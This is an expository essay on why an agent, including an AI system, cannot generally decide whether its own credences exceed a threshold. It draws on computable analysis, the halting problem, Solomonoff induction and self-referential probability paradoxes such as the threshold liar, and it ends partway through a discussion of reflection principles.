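# Why an AI system cannot know its own credences exactly: limits from computable analysis

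## Credences as numbers that a program can only approximate

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent assigns to a statement. A user might ask an AI weather-forecasting system, "Is your credence in rain tomorrow above 0.7?" Answering seems to require only finding one number and comparing it with 0.7.

If a system stores a credence as a fraction, it can check exactly whether that credence is above a given threshold, such as whether 3/4 is above 7/10. But many probabilities come from calculations that never finish, such as infinite sums, and a program can only get closer and closer to their values. Computable analysis, the theory of what programs can do with real numbers, shows that no general procedure answers every threshold question about such numbers. Once the system has credences about its own credences, self-reference causes further problems, which remain even if every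 credence is an exact fraction.

### Agents with credences about themselves

Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies norms for degrees of belief, treats a credence as a real number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The entry also links credences to betting: the more strongly someone believes that it will rain, the more that person should be willing to pay for a bet on rain. Whether the forecaster's credence in rain is above or below 0.7 can therefore matter in practice. If a bet costs 70 dollars and pays 100 dollars if it rains, the forecaster expects to gain money when its credence is above 0.7, lose money when it is below 0.7, and break even when it is exactly 0.7.

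The agents in most textbook models have credences about things like the weather, but none about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate what these models omit with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he never has to think about his own mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her future actions are facts about that environment, and she has to reason about them as she does about the rest of it.

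Emmy is a self-modelling agent, meaning an agent with credences about its own credences and choices. A flood-warning system would also need to be self-modelling if it issued a warning whenever its credence in a flood exceeded 0.7 and also had to forecast tomorrow's traffic. Because the traffic depends on whether a warning goes out, the system would need a credence about whether its own credence in a flood exceeds 0.7.

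Theorists have begun to define agents like this, usually starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which spreads its credence over all computable environments. AIXI is not itself computable, so it is not one of the things it can reason about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a variant, Self-AIXI, that is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a predictive model whose possible universes include some that contain agents using the same model.

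### How a program handles a real number

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proposes to study agents whose credences a program can compute, with no limit on the program's time or memory. This assumption is generous, so if even such an agent cannot do something, no real agent can, human or animal.

A real number is computable if some program can return, for each whole number n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. π is computable in this sense, although no program can print all of its digits, since they never end. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) recounts that Émile Borel gave almost the same definition around 1912, two decades before anyone had a precise notion of a program. The important part of the definition is the guarantee on the error. Once a program has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, whatever digits come later.

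Credences can be numbers of this sort. Suppose the forecasting system treats showers as independent events that arrive at a steady average rate of 1.2 a day. The standard formula then gives a credence of 1 − e^(−1.2) in at least one shower tomorrow, where e is the constant 2.718… No fraction equals this number, but the following sum approaches it:

1.2 − 1.2²/2 + 1.2³/6 − 1.2⁴/24 + …

The terms shrink and alternate in sign, so the error at any stage is smaller than the next term. To get within 2⁻ⁿ of the sum, a program adds terms until the next one is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ.

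| n | Permitted error, 2⁻ⁿ | Fraction returned | Range that must contain the credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.768 | 0.518 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6816 | 0.619 to 0.744 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.7023 | 0.694 to 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.6982 | 0.697 to 0.699 |

The credence is about 0.6988. At n = 7 the program returns a fraction above 0.7, so a system that only compared this fraction with 0.7 would give the wrong answer. At n = 10 the whole range lies below 0.7, so the answer is certainly no. But the system could not have known beforehand that 10 would be enough, because the n it needs depends on how close the credence is to 0.7, which is roughly what the user was asking. If the credence were exactly 0.7, no n would be enough.

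Programs also have to calculate with credences, and they do this with approximations too. A function on the reals is computable if some program can turn approximations of the input into approximations of the output, to any required accuracy. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* uses squaring as an example. Let x be the credence in rain on Saturday, and suppose that Sunday is independent of Saturday and has the same chance of rain. The credence in rain on both days is then x². To get within 2⁻ⁿ of x², the program takes a fraction q within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of x, replaces q with 1 if it is larger than 1, and returns q². This is close enough because q² − x² equals (q − x)(q + x), and q + x is at most 2. The program therefore needs only one more binary place of accuracy in the input than in the output, and it never needs the exact value of x. *Computing over the Reals* treats eˣ in the same way and adds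 that the output of one such program can serve as the input of another, which makes long calculations with real numbers possible.

A program has to produce each approximation after reading only finitely much of its input. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) explains that this is why every computable function on the reals is continuous, meaning its output cannot jump. Squaring is continuous, but a function that gives 1 for credences above 0.7 and 0 for all others is not computable, because it jumps at 0.7.

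### Confirming a yes, and guessing without an error bound

A question is semidecidable if a program can confirm every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a given program ever stops is semidecidable, because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. If it never stops, we can't learn that just by waiting.

The halting problem is to find one program that correctly reports, in finite time, whether any given program ever stops. No such program exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a popular proof. If such a program did exist, a programmer could use it to build another program that, when given its own description as input, stops exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

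Quantities can be computable in a similarly weak sense. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses converge to it, with no known bound on the remaining error. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

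One such credence comes from a lottery over all programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The lottery draws program i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so program 1 has probability 1/2 and program 2 has probability 1/4. An agent's credence that the drawn program eventually stops should equal the total probability of all the programs that stop. The agent can approximate this total by running the first k programs for k steps each and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped. As k grows, this sum never falls, and it converges to the right credence.

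But no program can calculate how far the sum still has to rise. Suppose one could. The agent could then keep running programs until the sum was certain to be within 1/2048 of its final value. If program 10, whose probability is 1/1024, was still running at that point, it would never stop, because stopping would add more than the sum had left to gain. The same argument applies to every other program, so a general error bound would solve the halting problem. In 1949 Ernst Specker published a rising sequence of computable numbers built on this principle. Avigad and Brattka explain that no program can approximate its limit with a guaranteed error bound.

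### Having a credence, approximating it, and knowing a fact about it

An agent that has a credence may be unable to work it out, and even an agent that can work out its credence may not know whether it is above 0.7.

In the lottery, only one credence fits the agent's assumptions, yet no program can approximate that number to a requested error. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) shows that ordinary learning can lead to the same problem, even for credences that are not about programs. A Bayesian agent that receives new evidence should replace each old credence with the credence conditional on the evidence. Ackerman and colleagues construct two random quantities between 0 and 1 whose joint probabilities a program can compute, but for which no program can compute the conditional probabilities of the first quantity given the second, because these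 encode the halting problem. So an agent can start with computable credences, observe a number, and have no general method for computing the credences it should now have. However, the conditional probabilities become computable if independent computable noise with a smooth enough bounded density blurs the observation, and most real measurements are noisy.

In 1936 Alan Turing defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can write down, but a year later he published a correction that used approximations instead. Avigad and Brattka explain the problem with the first definition using a program that returns 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on. The first binary digit of the number it is approximating is 1 if the number lies above 1/2 and 0 if it lies below, and at any point the next approximation might come out slightly to one side. Every number that a program can approximate also has a program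 that writes its digits, but no general method can turn the first program into the second. Similarly, an agent that can approximate all its credences as closely as it likes may have no method for telling which side of a threshold they fall on.

An agent can also know a fact about a credence that it cannot approximate. For example, if program 1 in the lottery stops after three steps, the agent knows that its credence is at least 1/2.

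One could object that this argument takes the idea of credences as real numbers too seriously. Lopez-Wild mentions the worry that nobody has a principled reason to call the chance of rain 60% rather than 63.45%. An alternative is to define a system's credence as the fraction stored in its memory. A forecaster that stops at n = 7 then has a credence of 0.7023, and "yes, above 0.7" is the correct answer. This definition removes the limit that comes from comparing real numbers, but it also lets the stored credence differ from what the system's own model implies. The forecaster would now buy the 70-dollar bet, which is worth about 69.88 dollars according to its model. That may well be acceptable when the errors are small.

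Self-reference creates a separate limit, though both limits involve a jump at a threshold, where a tiny change in a credence turns a no into a yes. A forecaster comparing its credence with 0.7 cannot settle the answer while its approximations fall on both sides of 0.7, however close together they are. The self-referential case is a sentence stating that the agent's credence in that very sentence is below 0.7. An agent certain of its own credence has no good number to choose, because the sentence is true and deserves a credence of 1 if the agent's credence is below 0.7, but is false and deserves 0 if the credence is 0.7 or higher.

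## Why no program can decide whether a credence exceeds a threshold

A threshold statement is a claim that a credence lies above or below a fixed number. Suppose a program could decide every statement of the form "this credence is above 0.7". For any n, it can request an approximation qₙ that lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the credence. After finitely many requests, it must stop and answer yes or no, and the answer must be right for every credence from 0 to 1.

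If a program correctly answers that a credence of exactly 0.7 is not above 0.7, it will give the wrong answer for some slightly higher credence. When the credence is exactly 0.7, we can return the fraction 7/10 every time the program requests an approximation. The program must eventually stop and answer no. Suppose it does this after reading q₀ to q₂₀. Now take a credence of 0.7 + 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.70000095. The fraction 7/10 is within 2⁻²⁰ of this credence too, so we can return it for all the same requests. The program reads the same input and again answers no, which is now wrong. A program that read as far as q₁₀₀₀ would fail in the same way at 0.7 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

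Asking whether the credence is at least 0.7 doesn't help, because the program would have to output yes at 0.7 and would then also output yes for a credence slightly below it.

### Tests that always stop

The same argument applies to yes-or-no tests with a threshold other than 0.7, or with no threshold at all. If a test stops for every credence from 0 to 1, and its answer depends only on the credence and not on which approximations of it the test reads, then the test gives the same answer for every credence.

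To prove this, we first show that every credence lies in a small interval on which the test's answer does not change. Pick a credence x and give the test approximations twice as accurate as it requires, so that qₙ lies within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of x. Let q_N be the last approximation the test reads before it stops, and let y be any credence within 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ of x. The distance from y to qₙ is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾, which is no more than 2⁻ⁿ for every n up to N. The approximations the test read are therefore also valid for y, so y gets the same answer as x.

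Suppose that the test answers yes for some credence and no for another. We test the credence halfway between them and keep a half that still has a yes at one end and a no at the other. Repeating this produces intervals that shrink to a single credence s. The test gives the same answer throughout some small interval around s. But after enough halvings, the interval we kept lies inside that small interval, and its two ends have different answers. This is a contradiction, so the test can't give both answers.

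Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018), in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces*, state the theorem for any connected space, roughly a space that does not fall into separate pieces. They are concerned with software that controls physical machinery and has to make yes-or-no decisions about positions, times and probabilities. Weihrauch, in *The Computable Multi-Functions on Multi-represented Sets are Closed under Programming*, gives the version for sets of real numbers, in which only the empty set and the whole line have an exact membership test. Avigad and Brattka credit Borel with noticing, before computers existed, that we can detect a difference between two computable numbers by calculating both precisely enough, but that we generally don't know in advance whether they are equal. H. Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can decide whether two such numbers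 are equal.

### A credence that encodes the halting problem

In the continuity proof, the program receives approximations one at a time and has no other information about where they come from. An AI system might be able to inspect the code that calculates its credence, which seems to offer a way around the proof. If the code only returns 7/10 every time, the system can conclude that the credence is exactly 0.7.

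The halting problem rules out this escape. For any machine M, define a number x as follows:

- x = 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if M stops at step t
- x = 1/2 if M never stops

A program can approximate x to within any requested error, even though it may never determine whether M stops. To get within 2⁻ⁿ, it runs M for n steps. If M stops within those n steps, at step t, the program returns 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ, which is exactly x. Otherwise it returns 1/2. If M stops at a later step t, the error is 2⁻ᵗ, which is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, and if M never stops, the error is zero. For a machine that stops at step 6, the program returns 0.5 for every n up to 5 and 0.515625 for every n from 6 on.

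This x is also a reasonable credence. Suppose a random device draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent wins a prize if the number is below x. The agent's credence in winning should be x. The agent can easily find out whether it has won. If the draw is 0.53, for example, it runs M for five steps. If M has stopped, x is at least 0.53125 and the agent wins. If M hasn't stopped, x is at most 0.515625 and the agent loses. The agent could wait forever only if the draw were exactly 1/2, which has probability zero.

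Suppose a program could decide, from the code that approximates a credence, whether that credence exceeds 1/2. For any machine M, let x be 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if M stops at step t, and 1/2 if M never stops. We could then give the program the code that approximates x. A yes would mean that M stops and a no that it never stops, so the program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument works for other thresholds. For 0.7, we replace 1/2 with 0.7 and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ with 0.7 + 0.3 × 2⁻ᵗ.

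Reading the code does not help with other questions about real numbers whose answers jump. Avigad and Brattka describe a theorem, proved by Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and independently by Ceitin, that if a program computes a function by turning code for each computable input into code for the output, the function is still continuous on the computable reals.

The two proofs rule out different things. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could decide whether x exceeds 1/2 for every machine M by checking whether M stops. The continuity proof would still apply to this device if the approximations came from an outside source, such as a measuring instrument, because the device would have to answer after reading finitely many of them.

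### Confirming "above" and failing to confirm "equal"

A program can confirm that a credence is strictly above 0.7 whenever this is true. It requests better and better approximations and stops as soon as qₙ − 2⁻ⁿ is greater than 0.7. If the credence is above 0.7 by some gap d, the program stops by the time 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than d/2. A gap of 0.001 needs n = 11 at most, and a gap of one millionth needs n = 21. So "above 0.7" is semidecidable. "Below 0.7" is also semidecidable, by a search that stops as soon as qₙ + 2⁻ⁿ is less than 0.7.

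No such search can confirm that a credence is exactly 0.7. Even if every approximation the program reads is 7/10, any finite number of them also fits credences slightly above and slightly below 0.7. The program can only refute equality, by confirming that the credence is above or below 0.7. In *Computability over the Reals*, Ziegler advises against testing for equality in numerical work.

A program can also run the searches for "above" and "below" side by side and report whichever finishes. This comparison gives the right answer for every credence except 0.7, where it runs forever. Sherman and colleagues call it a partial test because it is undefined at that point. That one point is enough to prevent the program from deciding every case, since a long run doesn't show whether the credence is exactly 0.7 or just very close.

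Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* gives a reason to think that an agent can have precise credences even if it cannot recognise ties. The agents in the paper start with no numbers, only comparisons between events, such as "rain is less likely than sun". Lopez-Wild requires that a program can confirm every true strict comparison between simple events, but not that it can recognise when two events are equally likely. If the comparisons also satisfy the usual axioms, and the agent can always split an event it considers possible into less likely parts, then exactly one assignment of probabilities fits the comparisons, and a program can calculate the probability of any simple event to any accuracy.

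The same idea works for a single number x. If a program can confirm every true statement of the form "x is above a" and "x is below b", for all fractions a and b, it can search for two fractions within 2⁻ⁿ of each other that it can confirm x lies between. Either fraction then approximates x with an error of less than 2⁻ⁿ.

### One procedure for all credences

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all credences. For any one credence and threshold, some program still gives the correct answer. That answer is either yes or no, so either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" is correct, though it may be difficult to find out which.

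For example, let M search through all proofs from the standard axioms of set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. The corresponding x is above 1/2 exactly when the axioms are inconsistent. If they are consistent, the program that always prints "no" is correct about this x, but the axioms can't prove that it is, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove their own consistency.

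For some infinite families of credences, a single procedure can also decide whether each one exceeds the threshold. In the rain forecast, the credence in at least one shower was 1 − e^(−1.2). Johann Lambert proved in the eighteenth century that e raised to a non-zero fraction is never a fraction. So if the average number of showers a day is a positive fraction, the credence can't be exactly 0.7, and the side-by-side search for "above" and "below" always finishes. We can also be sure the search will finish if we know for some other reason that the credence differs from the threshold. If we know a minimum distance between them, we can calculate in advance how many approximations the search needs.

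The difference between single numbers and families also matters for the definition of a computable number. Turing's two definitions, by digits and by approximations, pick out the same numbers. Avigad and Brattka report that a third definition, which requires a program that decides every comparison between the number and a fraction, also picks out these numbers. If the number is a fraction, a programmer can build that fraction into the program, and if it isn't, a close enough approximation always settles the comparison. But Andrzej Mostowski proved that the definitions are not equivalent for sequences of numbers. Some sequences have one program that approximates every member but no program that prints the digits of every member, and others have a program for the digits but none for the comparisons. Specker had found the same pattern for single numbers when programs may use only loops whose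 number of rounds is known before they start (the primitive recursive programs). Mostowski wrote that whether this match was a coincidence was an open problem.

### Credences that arrive as exact fractions

The theorem does not apply to credences given as exact fractions, because a program can compare fractions by cross-multiplying. For example, 3/4 is greater than 7/10 because 3 × 10 is greater than 7 × 4. Lopez-Wild notes that every fraction has a finite code, while real numbers in general need infinite ones. The continuity proof fails here because no nearby credence has the same code as 7/10, so a program that has read the whole code has identified the number exactly.

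However, the program must receive the fraction in this form. The x that encodes the halting problem is always a fraction, either 1/2 or 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ, but its threshold question is still undecidable when the program receives only approximations or the code that generates them. A general method for turning that code into the exact fraction would solve the halting problem.

An agent can keep its credences exact for a long time. If it starts with finitely many hypotheses, and its credences and the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis are all fractions, then Bayesian updating only adds, multiplies and divides fractions. The results are also fractions, although their numerators and denominators can become very long. A model that stores finite-precision numbers can also compare a stored number with 0.7 exactly. Exact fractions do not help with the threshold liar, a sentence of the form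 "the agent's credence in this sentence is below r", where r is a given number.

The threshold problem disappears on an idealised machine proposed by Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale, which stores exact real numbers and compares two of them in one step. A later book on this model calls Turing's model inadequate as a foundation for scientific computing. Weihrauch replies that such machines are unrealistic, since physical computers can't store exact real numbers and have to round them. Rounding usually does little harm in arithmetic, but it may be disastrous if it makes a program take the wrong branch. Weihrauch's model, which works with approximations, is better for studying what an AI system could find out about its credences, because Blum, Shub and Smale assume that their machine can compare real numbers exactly.

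A quantity can be computable even if its definition includes a threshold. *Inequality tests in real number computation* points out that many functions defined by cases are computable, although a program can't calculate them by first checking which case applies. For example, the larger of x and 0.7 is defined as x if x is above 0.7, and as 0.7 otherwise. Trying to decide which case applies could take forever, but a program can instead return the larger of qₙ and 0.7, which is within 2⁻ⁿ of the right value. This works because both cases give 0.7 at the threshold, so the function has no jump.

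### The overlapping test

A program can always answer if we allow it some leeway near the threshold. An overlapping test uses two thresholds, a and b, with a below b, and answers either "above a" or "below b". When the credence lies between a and b, both answers are true, so the program can give either one.

The test chooses n large enough that 2⁻ⁿ is less than half the distance between a and b, then requests a fraction q within 2⁻ⁿ of the credence. If q is at or above the midpoint of a and b, it answers "above a", and otherwise it answers "below b". The answer is always true because the credence differs from q by less than half the distance between a and b. If q is at or above the midpoint, the credence must be above a, and if q is below the midpoint, the credence must be below b. The test always stops because it needs only one approximation.

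With a = 0.69 and b = 0.71, half the distance is 0.01, so n = 7 is enough. The forecaster's credence in rain was about 0.6988, and at n = 7 its program returned 0.7023, so the test outputs "above 0.69". Another program for the same credence might return 0.695, which is also within the permitted error, and the test would then output "below 0.71". Both results are true, but two systems with exactly the same credence can get different ones. One system can also get a different result if it recalculates its credence by another method.

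Better programming could not remove this dependence on the approximations. If the answer depended only on the credence, then by the continuity theorem it would be the same for every credence. But the test has to answer "below b" for credences at or below a, and "above a" for credences at or above b. So for at least one credence between a and b, different valid approximations must lead to different answers. Sherman and colleagues suggest treating such a test as nondeterministic, meaning that it may give different answers for the same number. They conclude that a useful test on the real numbers cannot both always stop and always give the same answer for the same number.

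The distance between the thresholds can be very small, but not zero. Halving it requires only one more binary place of accuracy, and thresholds one millionth apart need n = 21. In the halting example, let x encode whether M stops, and let the thresholds be 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰. The answer "above 1/2" proves that M stops, but "below 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰" proves only that M does not stop within its first ten steps, which we could have learned by running it. M may still stop later.

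Sometimes a program's intermediate answers depend on which approximations it receives, but its final result does not. Pauly, in *Computation with Real Numbers*, gives the example of finding where an increasing continuous function crosses zero between 0 and 1. The textbook method checks the function's sign at 0.5, and gets stuck if the function is exactly zero there. Pauly's program checks both 0.3 and 0.7. The function can't be zero at both, so the program waits until it has confirmed the sign at one of them, then discards the part of the interval that cannot contain the crossing. Each round removes at least 30% of the interval. Different approximations can lead the program to discard different parts, but it always converges to the same crossing.

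An agent that can run overlapping tests for all pairs of thresholds can also use them to approximate its credence to any requested error. Suppose it has a test for every pair of neighbouring tenths, and the test returns "above 0.5" for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and "below 0.7" for the pair 0.6 and 0.7. The credence then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so 0.6 is within 0.1 of it. A finer grid of thresholds gives a smaller error.

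### Credences that a program can approximate only from below

Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction on which AIXI relies, produces credences of that kind. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, whose program consists of random bits. Solomonoff's credence in a string w is the probability that the computer's output begins with w. Each program p that prints w adds 2^(−length of p), so that

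S(w) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with w.

(To avoid counting the same random bits twice, the sum leaves out longer programs that merely add bits to one already in it.)

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) approximates this sum in much the same way as the agent approximated its credence in the lottery over programs. The method runs all programs in parallel and adds the corresponding term whenever one of them finishes printing w, so the total rises towards S(w). If S(w) is above 0.7, the total will eventually pass 0.7, which confirms that S(w) is above the threshold. But if S(w) is below 0.7, the total stays below 0.7 without ever confirming it, because some program that is still running might push the total higher.

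With ordinary probabilities, we could get upper bounds by subtracting the lower bounds of the alternatives from 1. If the credence in rain is at least 0.6 and the credence in no rain is at least 0.39, then the credence in rain is at most 0.61. Subtraction also gives upper bounds on Solomonoff's credences, but they don't converge to the true value, because some programs print w and then never print another bit. These programs count towards S(w), but not towards the credence that the next bit is 0 or that it is 1, so the credences in the two continuations add up to less than S(w). Leike and Hutter note that if the credences did add up properly, we could compute them by approximating them from below.

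They prove that S is not computable by constructing a sequence that the agent predicts badly. Suppose a program could decide whether the agent's credence that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, is above 1/2. We could use it to generate a sequence that has a 0 whenever the answer is yes and a 1 whenever it is no. The agent's credence in each bit that actually occurs is then at most 1/2, so its credence in the first t bits is at most 2⁻ᵗ. But a program generates this sequence, and if that program is L bits long, it adds 2⁻ᴸ to the agent's credence in the first t bits, so that credence is at least 2⁻ᴸ for every t. The two bounds contradict each other once t is larger than L.

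A test with overlapping thresholds would lead to the same contradiction. Suppose the test answers either "above 0.4" or "below 0.6" for the credence that the next bit is 1, and a program makes that bit 0 after the first answer and 1 after the second. The agent's credence in each bit that occurs is then at most 0.6, so its credence in the first t bits is at most 0.6ᵗ. If the program is 1,000 bits long, that credence can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but 0.6ᵗ is smaller than that from t = 1,357 onwards. So no program can answer even approximate threshold questions for all such credences.

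The prediction of the next bit is harder to compute than S itself because it is a ratio, S(w followed by 1) divided by S(w), and a program can approximate both parts only from below. The estimated ratio rises when the estimate of the numerator rises and falls when the estimate of the denominator rises. These estimates converge, so the prediction is limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that no program can confirm every true statement that such a prediction is above a given fraction. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction therefore can't count on confirming that its credence in rain tomorrow, given the weather so far, is above 0.7.

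The four classes of quantities in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* correspond to different amounts of information about a credence. In the table, "yes" means that one program can do the task for all credences given in that form.

| What the program receives | Confirm "above c" | Confirm "below c" | Overlapping test | Decide "above c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact fraction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
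| Approximations with known error | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lower bounds that rise to the credence | yes | no | no | no |
| Guesses that converge, with no known error | no | no | no | no |

Solomonoff proposed rescaling the credences in the two possible next bits so that they sum to 1, but this doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled credences are limit-computable, but that a program can no longer approximate them from below. Another option is to leave out every program that prints only finitely many bits. That requires knowing which programs print forever, and for some universal computers the resulting credences are not even limit-computable.

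## Statements about their own probability

An agent that stores every credence as an exact fraction can compare any of them with any threshold, but it still cannot settle on a credence in the threshold liar. Let L be the liar for 1/2, which is true exactly when the agent's credence in L is below 1/2.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an everyday version of this problem from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't fake it. So she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If Alice knows all this and knows her own credence, no credence she could have is right.

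Alice could avoid the problem by doubting what she has heard about her boss, but the agent can't do the same with L, because arithmetic alone proves that L is true exactly when the agent's credence in L is below 1/2.

### Building the threshold liar

The diagonal lemma, which logicians also use to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems, supplies sentences like L. It applies to any language that can express basic arithmetic. For every property of sentences that the language can express, we can construct a sentence and prove that it is true exactly when it has that property. To apply the lemma to credences, we add a symbol P to the language and write P(φ) for the agent's credence in the sentence φ.

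We number all the formulas, so that claims about sentences become claims about numbers. Some formulas have a blank, such as "__ is even", and become sentences when we put a number in the blank. Let d(n) be the number of the sentence we get by putting n into the blank of formula n. If "__ is even" is formula 58, then d(58) is the number of the sentence "58 is even". A simple program can calculate d, so we can define d in arithmetic.

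Now take the formula "the credence in sentence number d(__) is below 1/2". This formula has a number too, which we call k. Putting k into its blank gives the sentence

L: the credence in sentence number d(k) is below 1/2.

By definition, d(k) is the number of the sentence we get by putting k into the blank of formula k, and that sentence is L. So L is true exactly when P(L) < 1/2. The same steps work for any other threshold.

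One could try to ban such sentences by adapting Tarski's approach to the ordinary liar paradox, with a hierarchy of languages in which each language can describe credences only in sentences of the languages below it. Campbell-Moore objects that such a hierarchy can't easily express general claims, such as "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some credences strictly between 0 and 1". Self-reference can also arise by accident. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate, Smith, remarks that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith is going to win the election, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is about itself. No rule of grammar could identify the remark as self-referential, because it refers to itself only if he wins.

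### An agent that is certain of its own credences

We can now state the contradiction exactly. Suppose that an agent satisfies two conditions:

- **Coherence.** Its credences follow the usual laws of probability. In particular, it gives equal credences to sentences that arithmetic proves equivalent, and if it is certain of a sentence, it gives credence 0 to the negation.
- **Introspection.** It gives credence 1 to every true threshold statement about its own credences.

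If P(L) is below 1/2, introspection makes the agent certain that P(L) is below 1/2. That statement is equivalent to L, so P(L) = 1. If P(L) is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of that, and therefore certain that L is false, so P(L) = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no agent satisfies both conditions. The proof doesn't involve programs, approximations or time, so an agent with unlimited computing power would have the same problem.

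A much weaker kind of self-knowledge can also lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) takes a small theory of credences, with a rule that the agent is certain of everything the theory proves, and adds the principle that if the agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain of it. Let M be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent is not certain of M, and suppose the agent is certain of M. By the principle, it is certain that it is certain of M. It also knows that M is false if it is certain of M, so it is certain that M is false. It can't be certain of both M and its negation, so it is not certain of M. This proves M, so by the rule the agent is certain of M, which is a contradiction.

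The principle may still be true of some agents. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in M is not certain of M, so the principle doesn't apply in that case. The contradiction arises when the principle becomes part of the theory, because the agent must then also be certain of everything that follows from it.

### A jump with no fixed point

Let f(c) be the credence that L would deserve if the agent's credence in L were c:

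- f(c) = 1 if c is below 1/2
- f(c) = 0 if c is 1/2 or more

The agent needs a fixed point of f, a credence c for which f(c) = c. There isn't one, because f takes only the values 0 and 1, with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The function jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, just as the answer to a threshold question jumps at the threshold.

If f were continuous, it would have a fixed point. Because f(c) always lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(c) − c is at least 0 when c = 0 and at most 0 when c = 1. The difference would also be continuous, so it would equal 0 for some c, and there f(c) = c. For example, suppose Alice's boss is less strict, and her chance of promotion falls steadily from 1 when her credence is 0.4 to 0 when it is 0.6. Then a credence of 0.5 gives her a chance of 0.5, so she can know her own credence and still be right.

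An agent usually has many credences, which can depend on each other, so we need a version for more than one number. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that if a set in finite-dimensional space is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, then every continuous map from the set to itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)

A continuous map must have a fixed point, but a map with a jump may have none, one or several. Campbell-Moore borrows the example of a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at least 1/2. Credences of 0 and 1 are both correct for her, so the map has two fixed points.

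Kakutani's theorem makes it possible to repair the liar's map. It covers maps that assign to each point x a set of points F(x), and guarantees that some x belongs to its own set F(x). The points must come from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space, each F(x) must be a non-empty convex subset of it, and the map must have a closed graph. A closed graph means that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) converge to y, then y belongs to F(x).

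For the liar, let F(c) contain only 1 when c is below 1/2, and only 0 when c is above 1/2. A closed graph then requires F(1/2) to contain both 0 and 1, and convexity requires it to contain everything in between. So F(1/2) contains 1/2, which is therefore a fixed point. An agent whose credence in L is exactly 1/2 may then have any credence at all in the statement that this credence is below 1/2. Reflective oracles have the same freedom at the threshold, where they answer at random.

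### The two reflection principles

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used this idea to construct credences about credences for a whole language. They were responding to a theorem Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. The theorem shows that an expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, a formula True for which True(A) holds exactly when A does. If it did, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

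*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to probabilities. If an agent gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, no formula of arithmetic can define its credences, because "has credence 1" would then define truth. Christiano and colleagues instead add P as a new symbol for the agent's credences and ask how closely the agent's beliefs about P can match its actual credences. In a draft excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they write that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

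A reflection principle is a rule that ties an agent's credences about its own credences to what those credences are. The natural one runs in both directions. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Inside the quotation marks, P is the symbol in the agent's language, and outside them it is the agent's actual credence.

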